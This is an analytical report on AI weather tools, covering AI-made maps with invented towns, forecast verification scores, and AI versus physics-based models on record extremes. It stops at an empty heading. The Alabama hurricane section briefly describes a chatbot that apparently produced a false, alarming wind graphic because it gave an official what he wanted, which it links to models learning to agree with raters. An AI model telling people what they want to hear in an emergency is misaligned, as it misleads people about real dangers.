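The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written entries that do not represent its official views. OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* moves quickly from the invented towns to the possibility of endangered lives "if people rely on inaccurate forecasts during emergencies". That conclusion needs three premises:

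1. The cause of the error can affect more than the harmless detail.
2. A check that should have caught the error was absent or failed.
3. Consequential content passes along the same path.

If all three are true, a trivial error is evidence of a failure mode that could injure someone, but otherwise it may be only embarrassing.

The cause affected more than the town names, since Mellen reports geographical errors too. A generator that invents a town can also move a river or a road, because it draws them all the same way. It is less clear whether the cause could have affected the forecast. The agency says AI made the base map, which suggests that the wind figures came from somewhere else. If staff added them afterwards, the generator could not have changed a 10% chance into 60%, but it could have put a correct figure beside the wrong place. If the generator redrew the whole picture, including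 the figures, it could have changed any of them.

The evidence of a failed check is much stronger. Anyone who compared the map with a road atlas would have noticed "Whata Bod", so either nobody checked the map or someone did and missed the error. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, told Mellen that people who aren't trained to check for hallucinations will not realize they are making a mistake. The post also lacked the label for experimental products, so two safeguards failed.

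A single published error can be strong evidence that an office's checks are weak. Suppose 80% of offices have a sound check that stops 95% of bad maps, and 20% have a weak one that stops only 20%. If both kinds of office draft bad maps equally often, offices with weak checks publish 16% of all bad maps drafted (0.2 × 0.8), and offices with sound checks publish 4% (0.8 × 0.05). A published bad map therefore has an 80% chance of coming from an office with a weak check.

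A visible error is weaker evidence about the agency as a whole. The National Weather Service has 122 local forecast offices. If all of them had the sound check and each drafted ten bad maps a year, about 61 bad maps would still be published annually, so finding one does not show that the agency's checks are generally poor. The Rapid City map suggests that the problem was not unique to Missoula, but two maps are too few to estimate a rate, and the second may have had a different cause.

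It is hardest to show that consequential content takes the same path. Formal warnings do not, because they reach phones through the federal alerting system. A fault in a social media graphic can enter that system only if someone copies it there. But weather offices also use social media to tell people about dangerous storms, and a resident may see the graphic before reading the warning. If the same staff made a flood map with the same tool, the map would get the same weak check.

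Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen that he did not think anyone would use generative AI for a high-impact event. He may be right about most forecasters, but the agency does not ban it, so keeping generative AI out of these events depends on the judgment of whoever is on shift.

### The forecast behind the graphic

Gloninger also gave the best argument against reading much into the map. He said a bad graphic does not mean that the science behind AI weather models is wrong, because the two are "very different." AI weather models don't produce town names, so "Orangeotild" would have appeared on the map even if the wind forecast had been perfect. A map without visible errors could also have shown a very inaccurate forecast.

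The objection holds against anyone who treats "AI" as a single thing that has now failed. Wardle worries that the public will do this, and that errors in graphics will turn people against unrelated tools that work. The confusion was easy to make because NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, had announced a new set of AI weather models the month before.

Residents receive a message or picture that somebody made from a weather model's output. If the picture puts the wind in the wrong valley, the quality of the model will not help them. Even if the forecast model is not to blame for the error, the publication process may be. An agency could test the two separately to learn more.

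| Part | What the Missoula map shows | A test that would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | It can invent place names and distort geography | Generate 50 maps and compare every label with an official list of place names |
| Publication process | At least one unlabeled, faulty map got through | Put false names into draft maps and count how many the reviewers catch |
| Wind forecast | Nothing about its accuracy | Compare many forecasts with wind measurements |

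Even if a test produced 50 maps and all were correct, the true rate of faulty maps could be as high as about 6%. That rate might be acceptable for a post about breezy weather if a person also checked every map, but it would be far too high for evacuation maps that went out unchecked.

### The Alabama hurricane graphic

In early October 2026, nine months after the Missoula post, a graphic with much more at stake appeared in Alabama as Hurricane Isaias approached the northern Gulf Coast. APR's *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (2026) reports that forecasters expected the storm to strengthen rapidly and bring a surge of 5 to 7 feet to parts of Alabama and Mississippi. Two Alabama cities urged tourists to leave immediately.

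A county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a hurricane might threaten the Alabama coast with a "sting jet" of high winds. He published it, and it was wrong. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety center at the University of Alabama, heard the story from a meteorologist. She told Grist that the manager wanted to focus local attention on the risk to his county and that the AI "did what he wanted it to do". Her account is second-hand and leaves out what the manager typed and how many people saw the graphic.

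If the account is accurate, the official responsible for the county's emergency response published a false wind threat during a major hurricane. Such an error could send crews to the wrong stretch of coast or persuade people elsewhere that they were safe, so showing that the system can make harmful errors doesn't require a long inference from a harmless one.

The cause may also have been different. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes an account in which post-training partly causes hallucination, because human raters prefer answers that agree with them and models learn to give such answers. A request for a graphic that emphasizes a county's danger invites this kind of agreement, whereas nobody asked the Missoula generator for imaginary towns.

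The Alabama error was harder to spot, too. A sting jet is a real phenomenon, a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends in some storms outside the tropics. A meteorologist might be suspicious of one in a Gulf hurricane, but the term would sound like expert knowledge to most other people. The person who requested the graphic also had to judge it, and the meteorologist in the story saw it only after publication.

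A count of visible errors can understate how many errors reach the public. Suppose an office drafts 50 graphics with an obvious error and 50 with a subtle one, and its reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Five obvious errors and 40 subtle ones will reach the public. Readers will notice the five but may never discover the 40. The errors that become news are likely to be the easiest to recognize, and so the least likely to mislead anyone.

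### When small errors predict large ones

Psychologist James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake by someone at the point of action, such as posting a map without reading it. Latent conditions are weaknesses, such as poor training or too few staff, that managers, designers and rule-makers have left in the system, sometimes for years. They do no harm until they combine with an active failure and the right circumstances.

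On Reason's view, a small error is valuable because it can expose a latent condition before anyone gets hurt. The Missoula error may have exposed several. Staff could use an image generator for public posts without breaking any rule, and nothing forced anyone to compare the labels with real place names. Hundreds of employees had also left the weather service in the past year through firings, retirements and resignations. That could have left less time for checking, although no evidence connects the departures to this map. If managers only told the forecaster to be more careful, all of these conditions would remain.

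In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion, but the ratio alone doesn't establish that.

Critics dispute both Heinrich's numbers and how people use them. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can examine Heinrich's original records, and argued that severe injuries often have different causes from frequent minor ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the Baker panel investigated safety at the company's US refineries. It concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe, though the number of slips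 and falls is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Heinrich's ratio would fail in the same way here. An office could publish 330 maps of mild winds with invented towns and never cause an injury, because the content is harmless, while another could publish a wrong evacuation map without a single odd place name beforehand. Small errors predict large ones when both have the same cause and must pass the same check, and when chance alone determines which message contains the error.

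Denver's misdirected "all clear", the second such error in a year, comes much closer to meeting those conditions. If an evacuation order goes through the same software and depends on the same precise work by an operator, it can go to the wrong people for the same reason. If the city misdirects two messages a year and one message in 20 is an evacuation order, it should expect to misdirect an evacuation order about once every ten years, assuming the error is equally likely for every kind of message.

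The same calculation for Missoula would need the number of faulty graphics the office publishes each year and the share of its AI-made graphics that concern dangerous weather. Neither figure is public. Even with both, the estimate could be wrong because forecasters may check graphics differently in an emergency. They may take more care over a flood map than over a routine wind forecast, which would make the estimate too high, but they may also have less time to check the map, which would make it too low.

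## Measuring forecast quality

Before an agency bases warnings on a forecast such as the one behind the Missoula map, it needs to test the forecast separately. The test needs to show how many events the forecast would catch and how many false alarms it would raise at the threshold where people will act. It also needs to show whether the stated probabilities are right, and whether the forecast puts the heaviest rain or strongest wind in the right place early enough to be useful. No single score measures all of this, and some widely used scores favor forecasts that would be useless for warnings.

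### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an office forecasts "flood" or "no flood" for one river every day for 1,000 days, and the river floods on 20 of them.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office forecast a flood | 15 hits | 30 false alarms | 45 |
| Office forecast no flood | 5 misses | 950 correct negatives | 955 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Meteorologists calculate several measures from these counts. The last column gives the results for an office that never forecasts a flood.

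| Measure | Formula | This office | Never forecasting a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 15/20 = 75% | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 30/45 = 67% | undefined |
| False alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) | 30/980 = 3.1% | 0% |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 15/50 = 30% | 0% |
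| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all days | 965/1,000 = 96.5% | 98% |

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events because nearly all the correct forecasts are for days when the event doesn't happen. An office that never forecast a flood would be 98% accurate, which is better than the real office, but it would miss every flood. The many days without floods also make the false alarm rate look low. An office could get a hit rate of 100% by forecasting a flood every day, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm ratio.

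The critical success index leaves out the easy dry days, but it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose a rival office scores 10 hits, 10 misses and 5 false alarms. Its index is 10/25, or 40%, which is better than the first office's 30%. But the hospital in the earlier example pays $20,000 to put up its barriers and loses $1 million in an unexpected flood. Following the first office's warnings would cost the hospital $5.9 million over the 1,000 days, compared with $10.3 million for the rival's.

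Twenty floods is also a small sample. With 15 hits out of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so a model that predicted 17 of the same floods would not be clearly better. The office has to decide in advance what counts as a hit. Under a loose definition, a forecast of flooding "somewhere in the county", issued ten minutes before the water arrived, could count as one even though it was too vague and too late to help anyone.

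### Scores for amounts and probabilities

Forecasts of how much rain will fall need a different kind of score. The most common is root mean square error:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here xᵢ is a forecast, yᵢ is what happened and n is the number of forecasts. Because of the squaring, one error of 4 inches adds as much to the sum as 16 errors of 1 inch. Forecasts that avoid large errors therefore score better on RMSE.

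For the probability of an event, the usual measure is the Brier score:

BS = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² over all forecasts, where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 10% or 50% gives 0.25. The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

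The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole range of possible amounts:

CRPS = ∫[F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the amount will be z or less, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the actual amount y was z or less and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The result has the same units as the forecast, and when the forecast is a single amount, it equals the size of the error.

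The CRPS is useful for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period whose spread represents uncertainty. Suppose half the forecasts in an ensemble give a creek 4 inches of rain and the other half give it none. If 4 inches fall, F(z) is 0.5 at every amount between 0 and 4 inches where it should have been 0, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 4, or 1 inch. The CRPS is also 1 inch if no rain falls. A single forecast of 2 inches would score 2 inches in either case. The ensemble gets the better, lower score because it includes both possibilities, but a single forecast of the correct amount would score 0.

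### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell days with an event from days without one. A forecast can have either quality without the other. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, use a formula that separates them:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

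Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the event's average frequency. For a river that floods on 2% of days, an office that forecasts a 2% chance every day has a Brier score of 0.0196, all of it uncertainty. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish dangerous days from safe ones. Suppose another office forecasts 40% before every flood and 30% on every other day. Its discrimination is perfect, but its miscalibration is so large that its score is 0.0954, almost five times as bad.

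A statistician could correct the 40% and 30% forecasts by changing them to 100% and 0%, but no such correction could help the office that always forecasts 2%. Until someone corrects the 40% and 30% forecasts, a hospital that relies on them and puts up its barriers at 2% or higher would put them up every day.

Miscalibration can account for much of the gap between two real systems. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of temperature near the ground over land worldwide in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than that of the European weather center's physics-based ensemble. A standard statistical correction lowered the ensemble's CRPS by 14%. The uncorrected ensemble was overconfident, and at short lead times its spread was only 65% to 70% of what would have matched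 its errors.

Some researchers recalibrate every model before comparing scores. This is fairer to models with different training, but the scores then measure only how well each forecast could perform if recalibrated. An agency that will use the raw forecasts also needs their scores before recalibration.

### Why squared error flattens peaks

Suppose a storm will drop 4 inches of rain on one of two neighboring valleys and none on the other. Each valley is equally likely to get the rain, and 3 inches is enough to cause a flood. A forecaster who picks one valley will be exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecast will be 4 inches too low in one valley and 4 inches too high in the other, which meteorologists call a double penalty. The mean squared error across the two valleys is 0 when the forecast is right and 16 when it is wrong, so it averages 8 over many such storms.

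Suppose a storm will drop 4 inches of rain on one of two valleys and none on the other, and each valley is equally likely to be hit. Four inches would flood a valley, but 2 inches would not. A forecast that picks one valley for the 4 inches is exactly right half the time and wrong by 4 inches in both valleys the other half, so its expected mean squared error is 8. A forecast of 2 inches in both valleys is always wrong by 2 inches, so its mean squared error is 4. The second forecast has half the error, yet it predicts no flood in either valley even though one of them is certain to flood.

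This holds for any uncertain amount Y. The expected squared error of a forecast x is

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is lowest when x equals the average outcome, E[Y]. The error that remains is the variance of the outcome, Var(Y), which the forecaster cannot change. Developers have trained many AI weather models to minimize squared error, so these models learn to forecast something close to that average. At longer lead times, the possible outcomes differ more and the averaged map becomes smoother.

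Training a forecasting model on a score changes what evaluators can conclude from that score. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that some training scores make forecasts too smooth, while others make them predict too much rain. Restoring the peaks lost to smoothing can make the score worse. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) explains that correcting a forecast's average bias reduces its squared error, but correcting its variability can increase it.

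Wessel and colleagues argue that this kind of smoothing is not a defect, because the model is doing what its developers trained it to do. They object to comparing its forecast with a single run of a physics-based model, which shows one possible storm instead of the average of many. The comparison does seem unfair, but a county that receives only the smoothed map will still see no flood on it. An ensemble avoids this problem. In the example, it would give each valley a 50% chance of 4 inches, and both valleys would probably get a warning under the cost-loss rule.

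### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it and blame those who did not. If they judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this statistical problem with the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

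They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated observations. Each was the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster would know and a part that nobody could predict. An "extremist" forecaster always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Over all the observations, the perfect forecast's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on the largest 5% of observations, the perfect forecast's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

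The reason is that an outcome is usually extreme partly because the unpredictable part was high. An honest forecaster could not have predicted that part, so the forecast looks too low in hindsight. The flood table has a simpler version of the same problem. Judged only on the 20 flood days, an office that forecast a flood every day would have a perfect record.

The days included in an evaluation can decide whether AI or physics-based weather models score better. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with the European center's main physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms.

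A fair test sets the threshold in advance and includes every day, giving more weight to errors near or above the threshold. The choice of weights still matters. With a threshold of 3 inches, one such score gives a penalty of 1 to a forecast of 2 inches when 4 fell, but a penalty of 3 to a forecast of 4 inches when 2 fell. Biegert and colleagues note that this may encourage forecasts that are too mild. A flood agency would probably want the larger penalty to go to the forecast that was too low.

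Studies of observed extremes can still be useful if they state their limits. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) includes a test on 120 observed extremes of rain and temperature. The paper explains that such a test cannot show whether a system identifies rare events across all the dates on which it issues forecasts.

### What tests of AI forecasts leave out

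In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) drew on a 2024 workshop of forecasters and researchers to list gaps in the assessment of AI weather models. They accept that the models do very well on simple overall scores, but argue that researchers are only beginning to learn where the forecasts are useful.

Test periods usually last one year, and at most a few. A single year has a 2% chance of including a flood that occurs on a river once in 50 years on average. Tests of physics-based models have the same weakness, but it is harder to fix for AI models because developers use most of the historical record for training. The 2026 paper *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* tested forecasts from 2024 because one of its models was trained on data through 2023. The next version of a model may also be trained on data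 from 2024.

Most tests also compare forecasts with analyses instead of observations. An analysis is a weather center's best estimate of the atmosphere at every point on a grid, made by combining observations with a physics-based model. A reanalysis does the same for past decades. Most AI weather models were trained on a European reanalysis called ERA5, and many evaluators score them against it. If the reanalysis shows 1.5 inches of rain where a gauge caught 2.2, a model that reproduces that error gets a perfect score. Bröcker and colleagues want more tests against observations, although they acknowledge that interpreting these takes expertise.

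Earlier researchers called a fuller evaluation of rainfall forecasts "urgently needed", and its absence may be the most serious gap for flood warnings. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) have since tested three AI weather models over Africa in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. Africa has few rain gauges and their number is falling, so they used three rainfall datasets that combine gauge and satellite data. After they recalibrated every model in the same way, the AI models had a median advantage of about 5% over the European physics-based ensemble. The AI models did better in wet regions, while the physics-based ensemble did better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid captures the effect of mountains on rain.

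A national weather service could not have learned this from a global average. However, to get more years of test data, the researchers accepted some overlap with the years that developers had used to fine-tune the models. The AI models also work on a grid of about 25 km, which is too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms.

The last gap is physical consistency. Engineers build rules such as conservation of mass into physics-based models, so a violation means there is a mistake in the design or code. Bröcker and colleagues write that for AI models, obeying such rules is at best "an acquired trait". An AI model may obey them in every case researchers examine and still break them in an unusual storm.

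Ordinary scores may not reveal this, and they usually do not reveal hallucinations, which Ben-Bouallègue says also occur in generative weather models. He proposes a separate check, which he calls falsification, that rejects any forecast that is physically impossible. For example, one AI weather model has forecast negative rainfall, which is impossible but barely changes the RMSE if the value is only slightly below zero.

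Bröcker and colleagues also point out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. A vendor can report an accurate but misleading score by choosing the variable, region and period in which its model does best. An agency can prevent this by choosing the test itself before it sees any results.

### The WP-MIP comparison

WMO's Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which began in late 2024, is the main attempt to test all types of weather model under the same conditions. By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed and the archive held 42 sets of forecasts (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*). The project includes physics-based models, AI models and hybrids, in which a physics-based model follows an AI model's large-scale weather pattern and calculates the finer detail itself.

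Each institution supplies 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, one every three days. The organizers chose that year because many AI models had trained on data through 2022. In one set, the models start from their own centers' analyses, and in another they all start from the European center's. Comparing the two sets shows how much of a model's skill depends on its starting data. Evaluators can score the forecasts against analyses from five centers, so they don't have to judge any model only against its own center's analysis.

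The preliminary results cover temperatures about 5.5 km above the ground. AI models from Canada, Japan and the United States, all based on the published GraphCast design, had an RMSE similar to that of the European physics-based model. The European center's own AI model had a lower RMSE. Beyond day seven, the AI model from China's weather service had the lowest RMSE.

The Chinese model achieved that result through smoothing. Its developers had fine-tuned it to reduce errors as far as ten days ahead, and by day ten its winds were too weak even in patterns about 8,000 km across. In all the AI models, patterns smaller than about 2,000 km lost strength. The German AI model, trained only on three-hour steps, kept the most detail, but its errors grew faster. The hybrids had much more realistic detail than the AI models that guided them, but their RMSE was about 0.1 to 0.2 °C higher.

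An agency that ranked these models by RMSE alone would pick the smoothest one for long-range forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call good results on standard scores "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and their findings support that. The findings do not yet show which model would be best for warnings, because they concern temperatures 5.5 km up, and agencies do not base flood warnings on those. The project also covers only one year and has no ensembles. Further tests are planned for rainfall and extremes, and working forecasters will judge rainfall maps without knowing which model made them.

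More than 200 experts met in Montreal in October 2025 to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts. The project then drew up a plan that emphasizes Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions. WMO said results would appear in an American Meteorological Society collection from June 2026, and it intends to use them in future standards for forecast verification. Its Executive Council has also planned technical guidelines on AI prediction and a pilot study of river flood forecasts.

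### New methods or stricter use of existing ones

Wessel and colleagues defend existing methods, arguing that many reported weaknesses of AI models come from evaluators' poor choices, such as scoring a smoothed average against a single physics-based run. Meteorologists already have proper scores and calibration tests for ensembles, and these work the same way regardless of what produced the forecast. Most of the problems in this section also have familiar remedies: scoring every day, using gauges, keeping test years out of training, and reporting more than one measure.

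McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think that evaluators also need new methods, mainly for qualities that they take for granted in physics-based models. Evaluators did not routinely check whether a forecast was physically possible, because the equations mostly ensured that it was. When the same score is used for training and testing, a good result may show only that the training worked. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether evaluators should use different scores from developers, or whether that would put AI models at an unfair disadvantage. For warnings, fairness to the model matters less than whether the forecast works at the threshold where people act, so an agency should test it there regardless of how the developers trained it.

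Bröcker and colleagues worry that the needs of AI systems will shape new tests, rather than the other way around. They raise the idea of comparing forecasts and observations inside an AI model's compressed internal representation of the weather. This could help developers, but the comparison might miss any feature of a storm that the model had learned to leave out. A county official would also struggle to interpret the result, whereas anyone can understand a count such as 5 missed floods out of 20.

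The case for new methods is strongest for physical checks, where current methods are still immature. Ben-Bouallègue writes that researchers disagree about whether physical realism can be measured and, if so, how. For now, evaluators usually rely on a skilled person to spot faults, such as rain over a desert, by looking at the map.

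## Performance in rare and unprecedented events

A good overall score is weak evidence of how an AI weather model will perform on the rare days when people most need a warning. Researchers disagree about how well these models forecast such days. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested, and some of it will be hard to settle because the most dangerous events hardly ever happen.

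Several overlapping terms describe rare and unprecedented events. A rare event seldom occurs, whatever its strength. An extreme event exceeds a high threshold, often one exceeded on only 5% or 1% of past days at the same place. A record-breaking event exceeds every value recorded at a given place over a given period. An out-of-distribution event is unlike anything in a model's training data, so forecasting it requires the model to extrapolate beyond the range of that data.

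An event can fit one of these terms but not another. On July 19, 2022, London was hotter than on any July day between 1979 and 2017, but the data used to train a global AI weather model included many hotter days in Spain. Conversely, an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values, such as warm rain on unusually deep snow, can be out of distribution without breaking any record.

### How a model can lead on average and fail on rare events

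*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather, with the European center's main physics-based model on 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's average track error was 13.5% smaller for the 83 typhoons on ordinary paths and 32.9% smaller for the seven that looped, but 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. Weighting these percentages by the number of storms gives Pangu-Weather an overall advantage of about 12%, which would hide its weakness on sudden turns. Fourteen storms is a small sample, so the 9.4% difference could be partly due to chance.

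Developers train a model to reduce its average error. An error on a rare storm adds very little to that average, so training does little to correct it.

Another explanation is that the training data contain only coarse snapshots of the atmosphere. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and spread to larger scales, which is known as the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI weather models do not reproduce this effect, and argues that this is why they forecast large-scale weather so well. From coarse snapshots, the models learn how small disturbances usually affect large patterns without inheriting the rapid growth of errors. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-hour steps behaved more like real physics than the 24-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead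 of 9.3. It also had to take 24 times as many steps, which could account for some of the difference.

If this explanation is right, the coarse data that help a model forecast a typhoon's steering winds also leave out much of the storm's core. Xu and colleagues think the core matters most when the steering winds are weak, which is when storms are likely to turn suddenly.

Physics-based models have an advantage in principle in unprecedented weather, because their equations apply at 45 °C just as they do at 35 °C. Outside its training range, a neural network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. However, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that physics-based models' approximations of small-scale processes may work in most weather but do worse in extremes. Determining which weakness matters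 more requires testing.

### The April 2026 test on record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report the largest such test of the first well-known AI weather models. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits counted as a record. Developers had trained almost all of the AI models on the 1979–2017 period.

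In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a three-day heatwave over 500 cells, checked twice a day, would count as 3,000 records. The number of separate weather events was therefore far smaller. Even counted this way, the heat records made up only about 0.09% of the year's cases on land, too few to have much effect on an overall score.

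The researchers compared HRES, the European center's main physics-based model, with three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and operational versions of the first two. Across all cases, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

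The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. They forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, as if their output were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error for cold records hardly changed with the margin, and its forecasts for heat and wind records were only slightly too low. The AI models also forecast too few records, so they missed many that occurred, while HRES forecast about the right number.

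Testing forecasts only on cases that turned out to be extreme can favor models that predict extremes too often, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two checks. They repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. They also adjusted both models to catch the same share of records and counted false alarms, and HRES produced fewer.

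All of these AI models were deterministic, so each produced a single forecast instead of an ensemble. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the test, calls them an "older generation." Erich Fischer, who helped run the test, describes the result as a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. His warning is reasonable for an agency that uses these particular models, but whether the result applies to later ones depends on what caused the errors.

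### Whether the errors prove a failure to extrapolate

Zhang and colleagues took the steady growth of the errors as strong evidence that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show the same growth.

As in the earlier simulation of the forecaster's dilemma, suppose each day's departure from normal temperature combines a predictable part and an unpredictable one. If both follow a bell curve, then on average:

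shortfall = departure from normal × (unpredictable variance / total variance)

If the unpredictable part accounts for a tenth of the variance, the average forecast for days that turn out 10 °C above normal will be 9 °C above normal, a shortfall of 1 °C. For days 15 °C above normal, the shortfall will be 1.5 °C. The average shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, but this forecaster can still predict a record.

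HRES largely avoids this effect because it is a single physics-based run. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-hot days in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of its own center's ensemble more than 80% of the time. This is partly why it scores well on those days.

Averaging probably does not explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. It should hurt the AI models most in long-range forecasts, but HRES's advantage was largest at short range.

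The choice of reference data may explain some of that. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues compared most of the AI forecasts with ERA5 and the HRES forecasts with the European center's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored two-day forecasts from 2020 against each reference in turn. For heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the center's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models against both references. The evidence that the older AI models understate records is therefore much firmer for wind than for temperature.

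### Newer AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

Newer AI models produce ensembles, so they can give a record some probability even when their average forecast stays below it. Wessel and colleagues tested two such Google models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the European physics-based ensemble. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London in July 2022, the physics-based ensemble missed the record temperature entirely in its forecasts 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, GenCast in particular, gave it substantial probability.

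A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI models. The AI models still scored better on probability and intensity, but an agency that already corrects its forecasts would gain less from switching than the raw figures suggest.

In a further comparison with readings from 5,778 weather stations, 50% to 52% of records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Part of the reason so many records exceeded the forecasts may be that a thermometer measures one spot, while each forecast value covers a grid cell about 25 km wide.

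Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind in 2022, using a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold. For wind, three were 16% to 19% better, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

WeatherNext 2's lead over the physics-based ensemble for heat grew from 21% to 61% when the threshold was raised to two standard deviations beyond the old record. The standard deviation here measures how much each place's monthly extreme varies from year to year. The lead came from raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that hot, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the ensemble's.

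That could be a poor trade for users with cheap protection and large potential losses, such as the hospital with the flood barriers. A study by Olivetti and colleagues, reviewed by Messori and colleagues, compared HRES with the European center's own AI model on extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more events, which made it more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the loss. The AI model raised fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection is expensive. An agency therefore needs to know its users' cost-loss ratios to judge which model is better.

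The two tests of the 2022 forecasts also gave conflicting results for the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as it forecast, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast the most severe ones eight times too often. Different thresholds and grids may explain part of this, but the reference data also differ, which affects how many records count as missed. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the European center's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

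### Cyclones and the Dubai rainfall

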